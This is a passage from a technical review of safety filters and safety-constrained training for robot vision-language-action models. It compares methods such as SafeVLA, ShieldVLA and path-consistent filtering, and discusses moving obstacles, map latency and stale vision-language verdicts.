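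When the arm had to open the middle drawer, the system rescued 86 runs and broke 5, but when it had to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the system rescued 9 and broke 12. The learned world model predicted grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen in the simulator, and the arm sometimes tipped the bottle over. Errors like this would cause accidents if the system were used as a safety layer.

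Another experiment points to the same gap Bolla measured between detecting a failure and choosing what to do next. Crosby and colleagues replaced their progress estimate with one from an earlier method and changed nothing else. On four tasks, rescues fell from 211 to 152 and broken runs rose from 38 to 120. They suggest that the earlier estimate can still detect failures well but guides the planner poorly on how to respond.

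The system also ran on a real arm that had to open a lunchbox, with a different model in place of π0.5. The success rate rose from 40% over 120 runs to 60% over 50 runs. All 16 runs without an alarm succeeded, but only 14 of the 34 with an alarm did, so the system was weaker at correcting failures than at detecting them. The planner took 108 milliseconds per cycle, which was fast enough to run while the arm was working. Bolla's exact simulator was too slow for that, but its predictions were more reliable.

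## How corrections disturb the model, and training it to cope

In Crosby and colleagues' tests, the layer sometimes made a run fail by intervening when it should have left the arm alone. A correct intervention can also make a run fail. Suppose the filter pushes the sponge robot's gripper 6 centimetres to the left to clear an obstacle. No demonstrator ever moved the arm there, and the wrist camera now shows the table from an angle missing from the training data, so the model's next chunk is more likely to be wrong. If that chunk leads back towards the obstacle, the filter corrects it again, and the arm ends up even further from the positions in the training data.

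Models trained on demonstrations drift even without a filter, because a small error produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which makes the next error more likely. A filter's corrections cause larger disturbances, and they happen close to obstacles, where there is the least room for a bad proposal.

### Demonstrated states and filtered states

Huang and colleagues use two distributions to describe the problem. The first, p₀(s), is how often the demonstrations contain a state s, which includes the instruction, the camera images and the joint positions. The second, p_S(s), is how often the robot meets that state when it runs with the filter on. The difference between p₀ and p_S is the shift that interventions cause. Training makes the model accurate on p₀, but finishing the task depends on its accuracy on p_S. Nobody can sample p_S in advance, because it depends on the model, the filter and what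 is on the table.

Their remedy is to spend the same number of demonstrations on more varied ways of doing the task. They tested it on a real arm with two tasks, the sponge task and closing a drawer. Each model learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one kind:

- Ordinary: the demonstrator takes the direct path, and any obstacles stand out of the way.
- Varied: the path curves or runs further left or right, with no obstacle blocking it.
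- Avoiding: an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator goes over it or around either side.

An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test. The filter followed the VLSA filter's design. The table shows how often the arm finished the task in 20 attempts.

| Task | Model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoiding, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
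| Sponge | GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every attempt without the filter had a collision, and none of the 240 attempts with it did. The success rates in the filtered columns are therefore also safe success rates. Without the filter, the safe success rate was zero throughout, so the filter could not have lowered it. But π0.5 completed fewer tasks with the filter on. Its drop on the sponge task alone could be chance, but on the drawer task its successes fell from 9 to 1. GR00T N1.5 had fewer successes only on the drawer task, and the paper doesn't explain why the two models differ.

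Huang and colleagues also scored partial progress on the sponge task, using four milestones: approaching the sponge, grasping it, moving it to the basket and placing it inside. When trained on ordinary demonstrations and run with the filter, π0.5 averaged 0.13 out of 1. If the milestones count equally, at least 13 of the 20 runs failed before reaching the sponge.

The paper attributes these failures to unfamiliar states. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the stall described earlier, in which the model keeps proposing the only path it has learned and the filter keeps blocking it. An arm stuck in front of an obstacle may be in a familiar state. Varied demonstrations would help in both cases because they make more states familiar and give the model more paths to propose. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a count of interventions and a record of where each run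 ended, and the published results include neither.

Further tests strengthen the case that variety matters, whatever the mechanism. With the same number of demonstrations, safe success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrators used one, two and then three ways around the obstacle. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the varied and avoiding sets still gave safe success rates of 50% and 60%, against 5% for the ordinary set. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones of the drawer task, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts, compared with 5% after ordinary demonstrations alone.

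The gains also held for obstacles of new sizes, types and positions. In every such setting, training on either richer dataset beat ordinary training by at least 20 percentage points. With two obstacles in the way of the sponge, or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one in front of the drawer, π0.5 finished safely at least 55% of the time when trained with the richer data, but almost never with ordinary training.

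### What the coverage proposition proves

Huang and colleagues back the method with a short proposition. They measure the distance between two distributions q and r as

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds

which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. Let p_ν be the distribution of states in the new demonstrations and β their share of the whole dataset, so that the combined distribution is

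p_D′ = (1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν

According to the proposition, if the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones are, meaning TV(p_ν, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S), then the combined dataset is also closer to the filtered states than the ordinary demonstrations are, for any β above zero.

A made-up example with three regions of the table uses β = 0.75, as in the experiment, where 150 of the 200 demonstrations were new.

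| Share of time spent | Direct path | Left of it | Right of it | Distance to filtered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Varied demonstrations | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Combined dataset | 52.5% | 23.75% | 23.75% | 0.525 |
| Robot with filter | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0 |

The proof takes a few lines and uses only the triangle inequality. The difficult part is its condition that the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered states. Huang and colleagues assume this and can't check it while collecting data, because p_S isn't available then. If the filter pushes the arm upwards and the demonstrators only varied their paths sideways, the condition can fail and the proposition no longer applies.

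The proposition also treats p_S as fixed, although retraining changes it. In the example, a model that has learned to pass on the left may do so by itself, so the filter intervenes less and the arm visits different states. The combined dataset could in principle be closer to the old p_S and no closer to the new one. The proposition also does not show that the model will finish the task, because a model can have seen a state in training and still choose the wrong action there. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the mathematics.

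### Braking on the model's own path

A layer can also try to avoid causing the shift. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that changes only how fast the arm moves along the path the model chose. If a hand comes too close, the arm slows down or stops, then carries on once the hand has gone. They call this path-consistent filtering and apply it to VLAs and to diffusion policies, which generate chunks from random noise much as flow-matching models do.

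The filter adds up the displacements in a chunk to get a series of waypoints, then computes the fastest smooth motion through them that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Many times per chunk, it checks the next short piece of that motion followed by an emergency stop along the same path. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this time and all the space a person could reach. If the two don't overlap, the arm may move on. Otherwise, the filter executes the last emergency stop that passed the check.

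The safety proof relies on this routine. A safe stop is always available because the arm starts safe and takes each step only after the filter has verified a way to stop afterwards. The proof requires known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, on measurement errors and on how far the arm strays from its commanded path. In tasks without contact, the arm must be at a complete standstill whenever a collision is possible, though a person can still bump into it. For handing over objects or feeding someone, the filter permits light contact below an energy limit.

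If the model received the arm's speed as an input, slowing the arm would itself produce inputs unlike those in the training data, because the demonstrators moved at normal speed. Römer and colleagues therefore give the model only camera images and joint angles, which look much the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

They compared their filter with one based on a control barrier function in three simulated tasks where a sphere moved around on the table. Without a filter, the arm finished 70% of its runs. With path-consistent filtering, it finished 69% when no contact was allowed and 72% when light contact was allowed. With the barrier function, it finished only 4%. Planning a smooth motion through the whole chunk also helped, as a version that handled one action at a time finished only 41% and 44%.

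The results on a real arm are less extreme. The robot had to sort red blocks into a box while a person picked up the green ones. It succeeded in 80% of runs with path-consistent filtering, 43% with the barrier function and 77% with no filter, but every unfiltered run violated the safety rule. In the other real tasks, taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into a mouth (on a printed face in the counted runs), success stayed within 3 percentage points of the unfiltered rate, and there were no violations. Plots of the arm's paths in the sorting task show the barrier function pushing it out of the region the demonstrations covered, and it often failed to recover. These plots are more direct evidence of the shift than Huang and colleagues give.

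Braking preserves the model's competence if the hazard leaves, as people reaching for blocks do and as the sphere did. The obstacle in the sponge task stays in place, so a path-consistent filter would stop the arm in front of it and keep it there, safe and in a familiar state but with the sponge still in the gripper. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving hazards and leave static ones to future work on replanning. A system could brake for people and steer around objects, but steering would bring back the shift, so the model would still need demonstrations that prepare it for detours.

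### Practising with the filter on

Reinforcement learning can prepare the model for corrections more directly than demonstrations can. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. The filter can be on while the model practises, so the model learns from the states the filter actually produces.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter, then train the robot's task behaviour with that filter in place, and keep using the same filter after training. Their four-legged robots play a simulated game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Robots trained this way won more often than those trained with eight other safety methods.

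They also cite an earlier proof that filtering need not reduce the best performance a single robot can achieve. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. Such a filter doesn't change a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy remains available during training. Real filters are not perfect. The barrier function in the point-robot example, for instance, slowed the robot well before it had to. Training can adapt the model to this kind of caution but can't recover the lost speed.

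*FAITH* (2026) reports that without the filter's effect on the robot's motion during training, the learned behaviour earned less task reward because it never adapted to the corrections. Safety also got slightly worse. The paper suggests this happened because the unadapted model proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter.

However, a model that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. If the filter silently repairs every unsafe proposal, training does not teach the model to stop making them. This dependence is acceptable as long as the filter stays on and works.

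### A budget for violations

Training can also aim to make the model's own proposals safe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, do this with constrained reinforcement learning. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the training looks for the model with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit b:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the average reward that model π earns per run, and J_C is its average cost. (Both give slightly less weight to later steps.) To solve this, the training combines the two into a single quantity to maximise, J_R − λJ_C, in which the multiplier λ sets how much a violation counts. After each round it adjusts λ:

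λ_new = λ + α(J_C − b)

When the average cost is over the limit b, λ rises and the next round puts more weight on safety. λ falls when the cost is under the limit, though never below zero, which gives the reward more weight again. In one task, b was about 2.3 and the step size α was 0.035, so an average cost of 12 would raise λ by about 0.34 in one round, and an average cost of 1.3 would lower it by 0.035.

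The robot in the study has wheels and an arm and works in simulated homes. Five kinds of event count as violations: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting something it had seen earlier but no longer sees, damaging or displacing fragile items near its target, making a precariously placed object fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. In the study, b was set at 20% of the cost that the same robot incurred after training for task success alone.

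| Task | Training | Success | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Success only | 82.2% | 12.4 |
| Find an object | Fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Find an object | SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | Success only | 91.2% | 7.1 |
| Pick it up | Fixed penalty | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| Pick it up | SafeVLA | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | Success only | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | Fixed penalty | 45.0% | 18.2 |
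| Find it and pick it up | SafeVLA | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Violations fell by more than four fifths overall without any loss of success. The adjustable multiplier seems to matter, since in a separate comparison no fixed penalty that kept the cost within the limit reached the same success rate. The training scenes matter too. After training in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the robot had 5.0 violations per run when looking for an object, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

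SafeVLA also stayed fairly safe on tasks it could not complete. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot unfamiliar goals and instructions that made every model fail, the model trained only for success had about 72 violations per run, many of them repeated collisions, while SafeVLA had 2.2. This matters for a robot with a safety layer, because a model that keeps driving into a wall makes the layer intervene constantly.

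But the limit applies to the average number of violations per run. If a robot has no violations in 98 runs and 100 in each of two others, it averages 2.0 per run, which is within a limit of 2.3. SafeVLA did make the worst runs much less severe, although its objective doesn't require this. The worst run of the model trained for success alone had about 35 times as many violations as SafeVLA's worst run. The objective also counts all violations equally, so knocking a cup off a table weighs the same as pushing a knife off it. Almost all the evidence comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues deployed a trained model on a physical robot for a picking task, but they provide only videos of it and no violation counts.

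### Separating progress from recovery

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object to applying a single multiplier everywhere. When λ is high, training discourages risk even where the robot is in no danger, which can make it too cautious. They want training to reward progress where the robot is safe and recovery where it isn't.

Their method relies on the look-ahead score from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A network called a safety critic learns Q(o, a), an estimate of that score for taking action a on observation o. A threshold δ divides the training examples:

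- If Q > δ, the model learns only from the task reward, with no safety penalty at all.
- If Q ≤ δ, the model ignores the task reward and learns to change its action in the direction that raises Q.

A multiplier much like SafeVLA's remains, but it affects only the unsafe examples. The critic is used only in training, and afterwards the model runs without any safeguard.

The critic needs a safety margin for every image, but the images are unlabelled. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, therefore scores each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple statistical fit then converts the weighted scores into a margin, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

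Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, which they class as a filter that runs on top of a finished model. In the table, success means reaching the goal without any violations, and the number after the slash is the average safety cost per run.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% / 2.7 | 18% / 1.3 | 32% / 1.3 |
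| Small wheeled robot | 34% / 14.6 | 38% / 12.1 | 54% / 6.9 |
| Home robot, navigation | 59% / 1.8 | 24% / 1.2 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Home robot, fetching | 34% / 9.0 | 18% / 6.3 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 29% / 6.8 | 45% / 3.5 |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in all five tasks. Tayal and Nambi report that it reduced cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but weighting each task in their table equally gives about 47%. To check that the threshold was responsible, they tested the small wheeled robot with the same critic used as an ordinary penalty. Success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so most of the gain in success came from separating the two kinds of example.

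The benefit of the vision-language model's graded scores is less clear. When a plain collision signal replaced them, the wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8 and the arm's from 3.5 to 1.2, but both robots reached the goal much less often. On the fetching task, the plain signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60% but also raised the cost somewhat.

SafeVLA found the object in 86.5% of runs by its own paper's count. Under the stricter definition of success in Tayal and Nambi's tests, it reached the goal without a violation in 59% of runs, with nearly the same average cost. If the two sets of runs are comparable, about three in ten of its successful searches included at least one violation, as did close to half of its successful fetches.

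### Can training replace the layer?

Huang and colleagues tested this on the sponge task by switching the filter off. The table shows how often π0.5 avoided a collision.

| Demonstrations | Setting | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Familiar | 100% | 80% |
| Varied | Unfamiliar | 100% | 50% |
| Avoiding | Familiar | 100% | 65% |
| Avoiding | Unfamiliar | 100% | 35% |

Surprisingly, the model did no better when trained on demonstrations of people avoiding obstacles than when trained on varied paths without obstacles. With so few attempts, the difference may be due to chance. But a model trained without obstacles can hardly have learned to go around them, so much of its 80% score probably comes from curved paths that happen to miss the obstacle. That would also explain why its safety fell so far when the obstacle changed size or position.

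This is good evidence that richer demonstrations don't replace a filter. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because the training didn't penalise collisions. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA did penalise violations, so they are a better test of what training can achieve. Their models still had between 0.4 and 15 violations per run, and ShieldVLA's best safe success rate was 68%. Tayal and Nambi write that their safety claims are empirical rather than formal, and that the critic can learn the boundary only in places the robot visits during training. The critic therefore has the least chance to learn about rare dangers.

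Unfamiliar surroundings also raise the cost for trained models, though less sharply than in Huang and colleagues' test. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the scene, SafeVLA's violations per run rose to about 15 on the task of finding and picking up an object. ShieldVLA's cost on the same kind of task rose from 5.5 to 7.2 under its hardest combination of new colours and lighting.

The best case for dropping the layer comes from walking robots. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters a robot's actions with a control barrier function during training and adds a reward based on how safe the robot's proposed action was. The filter prevents catastrophic actions while the robot learns, and the reward discourages it from relying on the filter. After the filter was removed, a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs under commands that made ordinarily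 trained policies fail. Removing the filter also saves computing time, which is scarce on a humanoid, and avoids depending on a filter weakened by noisy sensor estimates of the robot's own state.

So a trained model can be safer than a badly informed filter, and VisionCBF's results on the fetching and reaching tasks support this. But VisionCBF was at a disadvantage because it corrected a model that had never been trained to cope with corrections. A fairer comparison would add a filter to a model trained like SafeVLA or ShieldVLA, but the main experiments in both papers run the trained model alone. Such a model should need fewer corrections, and the filter could catch some of the violations that remain after training. It is unknown whether corrections would disturb this model as badly as they disturbed π0.5, because a model that has learned to avoid danger has rarely been pushed away from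 it.

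## When the boundary in use no longer fits the world

The values a filter puts into its rule can be accurate when an episode starts and out of date a second later, even though the rule stays the same. This can happen when a person steps closer, a cup disappears behind the arm, the gripper picks up something long, or a vision-language model returns its assessment after the scene has changed. A badly translated rule is a different problem, because it is wrong from the start.

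### An obstacle that approaches

Take the point robot at (0, 0) again, with the round obstacle centred at (1, 0). As long as the obstacle stood still, the CBF condition capped the robot's forward speed at 0.375 metres per second. Now let the obstacle approach at 0.5 metres per second. The margin h then shrinks even if the robot does nothing, so its rate of change has a second term:

ḣ = ∇h · u + ∂h/∂t

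Here ∂h/∂t is the change due to the obstacle's own motion. At the start it is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the condition on the forward speed v becomes

−2v − 1 + 0.75 ≥ 0

This gives v ≤ −0.125, so the robot has to back away at 0.125 metres per second or faster. A filter that assumes a still obstacle allows the robot to move toward it at 0.375 metres per second.

The table compares three filters on this example. In each case, the model keeps proposing full speed ahead, the obstacle keeps approaching, and the filter continuously recomputes its output.

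| Information in the filter | Speed limit at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle's position at the start | 0.375 m/s forwards | Collision after 0.62 s |
| Obstacle's current position | 0.375 m/s forwards | Collision after 0.73 s |
| Current position and speed | 0.125 m/s backwards | No collision |

Tracking the position perfectly gains only a tenth of a second. The second filter slows the robot as the gap closes, but its condition does not require the robot to retreat until the obstacle has reached it.

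The third filter works only if the robot can get out of the way fast enough. The required retreat speed rises towards 0.5 metres per second as the obstacle gets closer. A robot that can reverse at no more than 0.3 metres per second has no permitted commands left when the obstacle is about 24 centimetres away.

Delay adds to the problem. Suppose the layer checks for the obstacle only when the model runs again, after the robot has executed 0.25 seconds of a chunk. The obstacle moves 12.5 centimetres in that time. If the robot holds the approved speed, it moves another 9.4, and the gap shrinks from 50 to 28 centimetres before a new image has any effect. If the obstacle's radius is enlarged by 12.5 centimetres to compensate, the filter would still approve 0.305 metres per second forwards, because the larger radius allows for the obstacle's movement up to the next check but not after it.

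The path-consistent filter of Römer and colleagues would stop the arm in such a case but not make it retreat. This is a reasonable standard for a slow arm with a soft gripper but a poor one for an arm holding a knife.

### Following one hazard with a camera

Agarwal measured how much protection a filter loses when its hazard moves, and how much of that protection tracking restores. The filter fits an ellipsoid to the hazard at the start of the episode. Every quarter of a second, it moves the ellipsoid's centre using optical flow, a method that follows a set of points from one camera image to the next. The ellipsoid keeps its original shape, orientation and height. If the points jump too far or the hazard's appearance no longer matches, the ellipsoid stays at its last accepted position while the software searches for the object. So when a hazard slips behind the arm, the forbidden region stays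 where it was, even if the hazard keeps moving.

In simulation, he ran π0.5 with a hazard that stood still or moved at 5 centimetres per second. He also ran the VLSA filter, which locates the hazard once and protects only the gripper. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, out of 624 for each kind of motion.

| Hazard | No filter | VLSA filter | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
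| Stands still | 83.5% | 22.8% | 21.2% |
| Circles with a radius of 2.5 cm | 78.9% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Moves 5 cm and stops | 72.8% | 42.5% | 25.3% |
| Moves 15 cm and stops | 53.0% | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| Moves 30 cm and stops | 46.0% | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Moves back and forth over 30 cm | 59.6% | 41.7% | 36.5% |
| Average | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |

The two filters perform almost equally well when the hazard stands still, so most of the difference in the other rows probably comes from tracking rather than from the extra coverage of the arm. Average safe success was 29.4% without a filter, 44.9% with the VLSA filter and 50.4% with the tracking filter, though the difference between the two filters is not statistically significant.

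The collision rates look worse than they are because an episode counts as a collision if anything moves the hazard by more than a millimetre, even if no contact with the robot was recorded. If only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard are counted, the averages are 53.9%, 23.6% and 13.2%.

Agarwal varied how often such a filter received an updated position for the hazard that moves 30 centimetres. With updates at least once a second, the collision rate stayed between 22.8 and 24.8%. It rose to 28.4% with an update every two seconds and to 30.0% with one every four, about the same as the 30.3% rate with no updates.

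With one update a second, this hazard moves only 5 centimetres between updates, but a hand moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second. The acceptable age of a position depends on the object's speed, so these figures don't carry over to people. Updating more than once a second brought no benefit, which Agarwal attributes to the tracker, whose position was off by nearly 5 centimetres at every update rate.

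Newer information can even be worse than old information. In another version, the software detected the hazard at regular intervals and fitted a new ellipsoid each time. To avoid confusing two objects, it accepted a new fit only if it was within 5 centimetres of the last accepted one. Once the hazard had moved further than that, the software rejected the correct position. It accepted at least one new fit in only 184 of 624 episodes, and the collision rate was 30.1%, no better than with the position frozen. When the hazard stood still, refitting raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the fitted shape varied from frame to frame.

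This filter also has no term for the hazard's speed, so it updates the ellipsoid's position but then treats it as stationary. The omission matters little at 5 centimetres per second, because accounting for that speed would lower the point robot's speed cap only from 0.375 to 0.325 metres per second. It would matter a great deal if the hazard were a person, who can move much faster.

On a small physical robot arm, Agarwal ran 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without, while someone carried a bottle or a box across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, and it finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

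### A map that includes the load

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does include the speed term. It protects the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding from everything the sensors detect.

The system divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then computes a single margin h for the entire free space by solving Poisson's equation:

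∇²h = f in the free space, with f < 0, and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

∇²h adds up how sharply h curves in the three directions of space. A negative f makes h bulge upwards between the obstacles, like a sheet pinned down along their outlines and pushed up from below. h is therefore positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, whatever its shape. The filter imposes the CBF condition, including the ∂h/∂t term, at several hundred points on the arm. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between those points so that nothing can pass between them.

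Smaller cells make the map more out of date because each update takes longer. For a workspace 2.4 metres across, one update with 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. An obstacle moving at half a metre per second travels 13 centimetres in that time, so the map would misplace it by more than a dozen cells. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and add 1-centimetre cells only around the task. An update then takes 8.5 milliseconds, and the same obstacle moves less than half a centimetre in that time.

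Picking something up also makes a boundary out of date. A filter that protects the gripper's outline leaves the far end of a long spoon unprotected once the gripper closes on it. When this system detects a grasp, it puts a bounding volume around the object and adds points on its surface to those on the arm. The proof for the held object assumes that it stays inside this volume and that the map contains the real obstacles.

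The obstacles in the SafeLIBERO tests stand still, and every filter used with π0.5 received the simulator's labels for them.

| Filter | Success | Collision avoided | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, held object ignored | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Adding the load cut the collision rate from 23.3% to 8.8%. The whole-arm filter had about a third as many collisions as the VLSA filter but no more safe successes, because the arm failed to finish more often. On the tasks that vary the target object, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, after a correction had pushed the arm off its path, the model sometimes reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

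A load's weight also changes how quickly the arm can stop. If a heavy pan halves the deceleration the motors can manage, the arm needs twice the distance to stop. The whole-arm filter limits joint velocities and assumes that the arm's controller follows them closely, so a load heavy enough to prevent this would invalidate the guarantee, even with a perfect map.

On a real arm, the model ran 10 times a second, the map and its margin 40 times, and the filter 150 times. In one continuous trial, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The calculated margin stayed positive throughout, and the arm resumed work whenever the space cleared. This was a demonstration and did not include collision rates for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues identify two limits on obstacle speed but give no figure for either. The map lags further behind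 a faster obstacle, and a fast enough one requires a retreat that the joints cannot manage.

### Slow judgement and fast enforcement

A map of occupied cells doesn't distinguish a child from a cardboard box. A vision-language model can, but it might take a second. The usual solution is to have the slow model interpret the scene about once a second and set the limits, such as how much room each object needs, while a fast filter enforces them about 100 times a second.

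Around a hundred fast decisions then depend on each slow one. A person walking at half a metre per second covers 50 centimetres between two slow updates, which is the whole distance that the point robot started with. The fast part therefore has to keep track of where things are, while the slow model can supply information that changes slowly, such as which object is a person or which pan is hot.

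Kim and colleagues argue for separate layers partly because of this difference in speed. Their gate for plans should catch a misunderstood instruction before the robot starts, and their gate for motor commands should catch what goes wrong afterwards, since disturbances or errors in the robot's position can make a sensible plan unsafe. They add that engineers can test, replace and update separate modules without retraining the rest. A single learned guard would need retraining whenever the requirements changed, and its training data would contain few of the rare catastrophes it has to prevent.

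The paper's main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. Under a fixed rule against hot objects near children, the plan gate rejects the plan, and the robot freezes mid-movement, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues propose that the slow layer should turn its judgement into a constraint the fast layer can enforce. Here the constraint is a forbidden region that moves with the child and has a radius of 1 metre, instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough for ordinary collision avoidance. The robot continues more slowly by another route, and stops or asks a person only if the fast gate can't keep that distance.

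The example leaves out the time before the slow layer detects the child. Suppose the child comes in just after an update. For the next second or more, the fast layer may track the child perfectly as a moving object but still apply the 0.3-metre limit. By the time the slow layer raises the limit to 1 metre, the child could be 0.4 metres away. The robot would then be 60 centimetres inside the forbidden region, even though it had followed every instruction.

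Kim and colleagues suggest that the fast gate make conservative adjustments for this gap while the slow model is still reasoning. They don't work out how large the adjustments should be or when they should end. One option is to give every new moving object the full metre until the slow model has identified it, but the robot would then also stop for a rolling ball.

The slow model may also misjudge when a hazard occurs. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models as safety guards on videos filmed from the robot's point of view. The guards recognised videos that contained a hazard but often missed the moment it occurred. Such a guard can do well on a test that scores whole videos but be of little use to a fast filter, which needs the limit to change at the right time.

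Even as separate modules, the guard and the robot's model may overlook the same hazard if they learned from much the same data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call for ways to measure how independent two such models are. The argument from speed is hard to dispute, but the claim that a modular design can cover meaning, motion and human expectations together still needs testing.

### A margin that grows with the age of the verdict

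The age-aware filter deals directly with the time between two verdicts. It comes from an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A fixed camera films a small robot arm, and a small vision-language model counts the human hands in the image. The system classes an intruder as a person if there is at least one hand and as an object otherwise. A faster detector tracks the intruder's position. The filter holds the arm back from a person and steers it around an object.

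The filter keeps a number p between 0 and 1 for its belief that the intruder is a person. As a verdict ages, p drifts back towards a cautious default:

p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−λτ)

τ is the age of the verdict, p₁ the belief just after it, p₀ the default, and λ the speed of the drift. The radius of the forbidden region depends on p:

r = r_object + c + vT + p(τ)·Δ + b

The first three terms are the intruder's measured radius, a small clearance c, and how far the gap could shrink at speed v during the system's reaction time T. Δ is the extra room a person gets, and b is a fixed buffer. On the real arm, Δ was 48 millimetres and b was 12.

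If a confident "object" verdict sets p to 0.04, the default is 0.7 and λ is one per second (the last two values are made up for illustration), the extra room is 2 millimetres at first and 22 millimetres after one second without an update. After a "person" verdict, the radius slowly shrinks towards the default, which is still high enough to keep the arm on hold. If the tracked shape suddenly jumps or changes size, the filter resets p to the default, so the verdict on a box doesn't carry over to a hand that takes its place.

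The preprint proves that the gripper keeps the full distance for a person under several assumptions. The measured outline must contain the whole intrusion in the plane of the table, there must be known limits on the closing speed and the reaction time, and the arm must carry out the checked command. In addition, p must never fall below some value p_min while a person is present, and the buffer has to make up the difference:

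b ≥ (1 − p_min)·Δ

With a buffer of 12 millimetres, p would have to be at least 0.75 whenever a person is there. But a hand can arrive just after a confident "object" verdict, when p is about 0.04. The preprint acknowledges that its physical trials did not meet the condition. Covering that case would take a buffer of 46 millimetres, which would also make the verdicts nearly irrelevant, since every box would get nearly the full distance for a person.

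The experimental evidence is modest and comes from a simplified simulation in which an object turned into a person between two verdicts. Without a buffer, the age-aware rule kept the arm's tool away from the person significantly more often than a rule that trusted the latest verdict regardless of its age. When both rules had the same buffer, the difference disappeared, apparently because the wider region kept the tool beside the hazard for longer.

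On the real arm, the rule that relied on the latest verdict completed all six of its runs, but in one the tool ended up inside the detected outline of a box. According to the log, the detector had lost the box for four control steps, and the arm had started moving again during that time. The failure therefore came from the lost detection, not from an old verdict. The age-aware rule kept the tool clear in all three of its runs and completed two. Three runs are far too few to establish that this rule is safer, and they were also the only runs with the buffer.

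In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a vision-language model adjusts a mobile robot's barrier function while the robot drives. The system also has an explicit indicator of stale information and a conservative fallback.

### Who may change a limit

Old or uncertain evidence is enough to justify tightening a limit, as when the age-aware filter widens its region only because time has passed. But loosening a limit should require fresh evidence from a source that the model's plan cannot influence. Otherwise one error can both produce a dangerous action and remove the protection against it.

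The attention-guided filter of Park and colleagues breaks this rule, because it takes an object off the obstacle list when the model's attention settles on it. In the system of Wilkinson and colleagues, the task description identifies the target, and a separate object detector draws the box that the software clears from the map, so the model cannot remove an object from the map by reaching for it. The box is still a weak point, because the software would presumably clear a hand inside it as well.

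A plan can also physically affect the evidence. If the arm moves between the camera and a person's hand, the next image shows no hand, and a monitor that counts hands will report an object. The whole-arm filter's map handles this better because it clears a cell only when a sensor has seen past it, so an object behind the arm stays on the map at its last known place. This protects a cup that hasn't moved, but not a person who has kept walking while hidden behind the arm.

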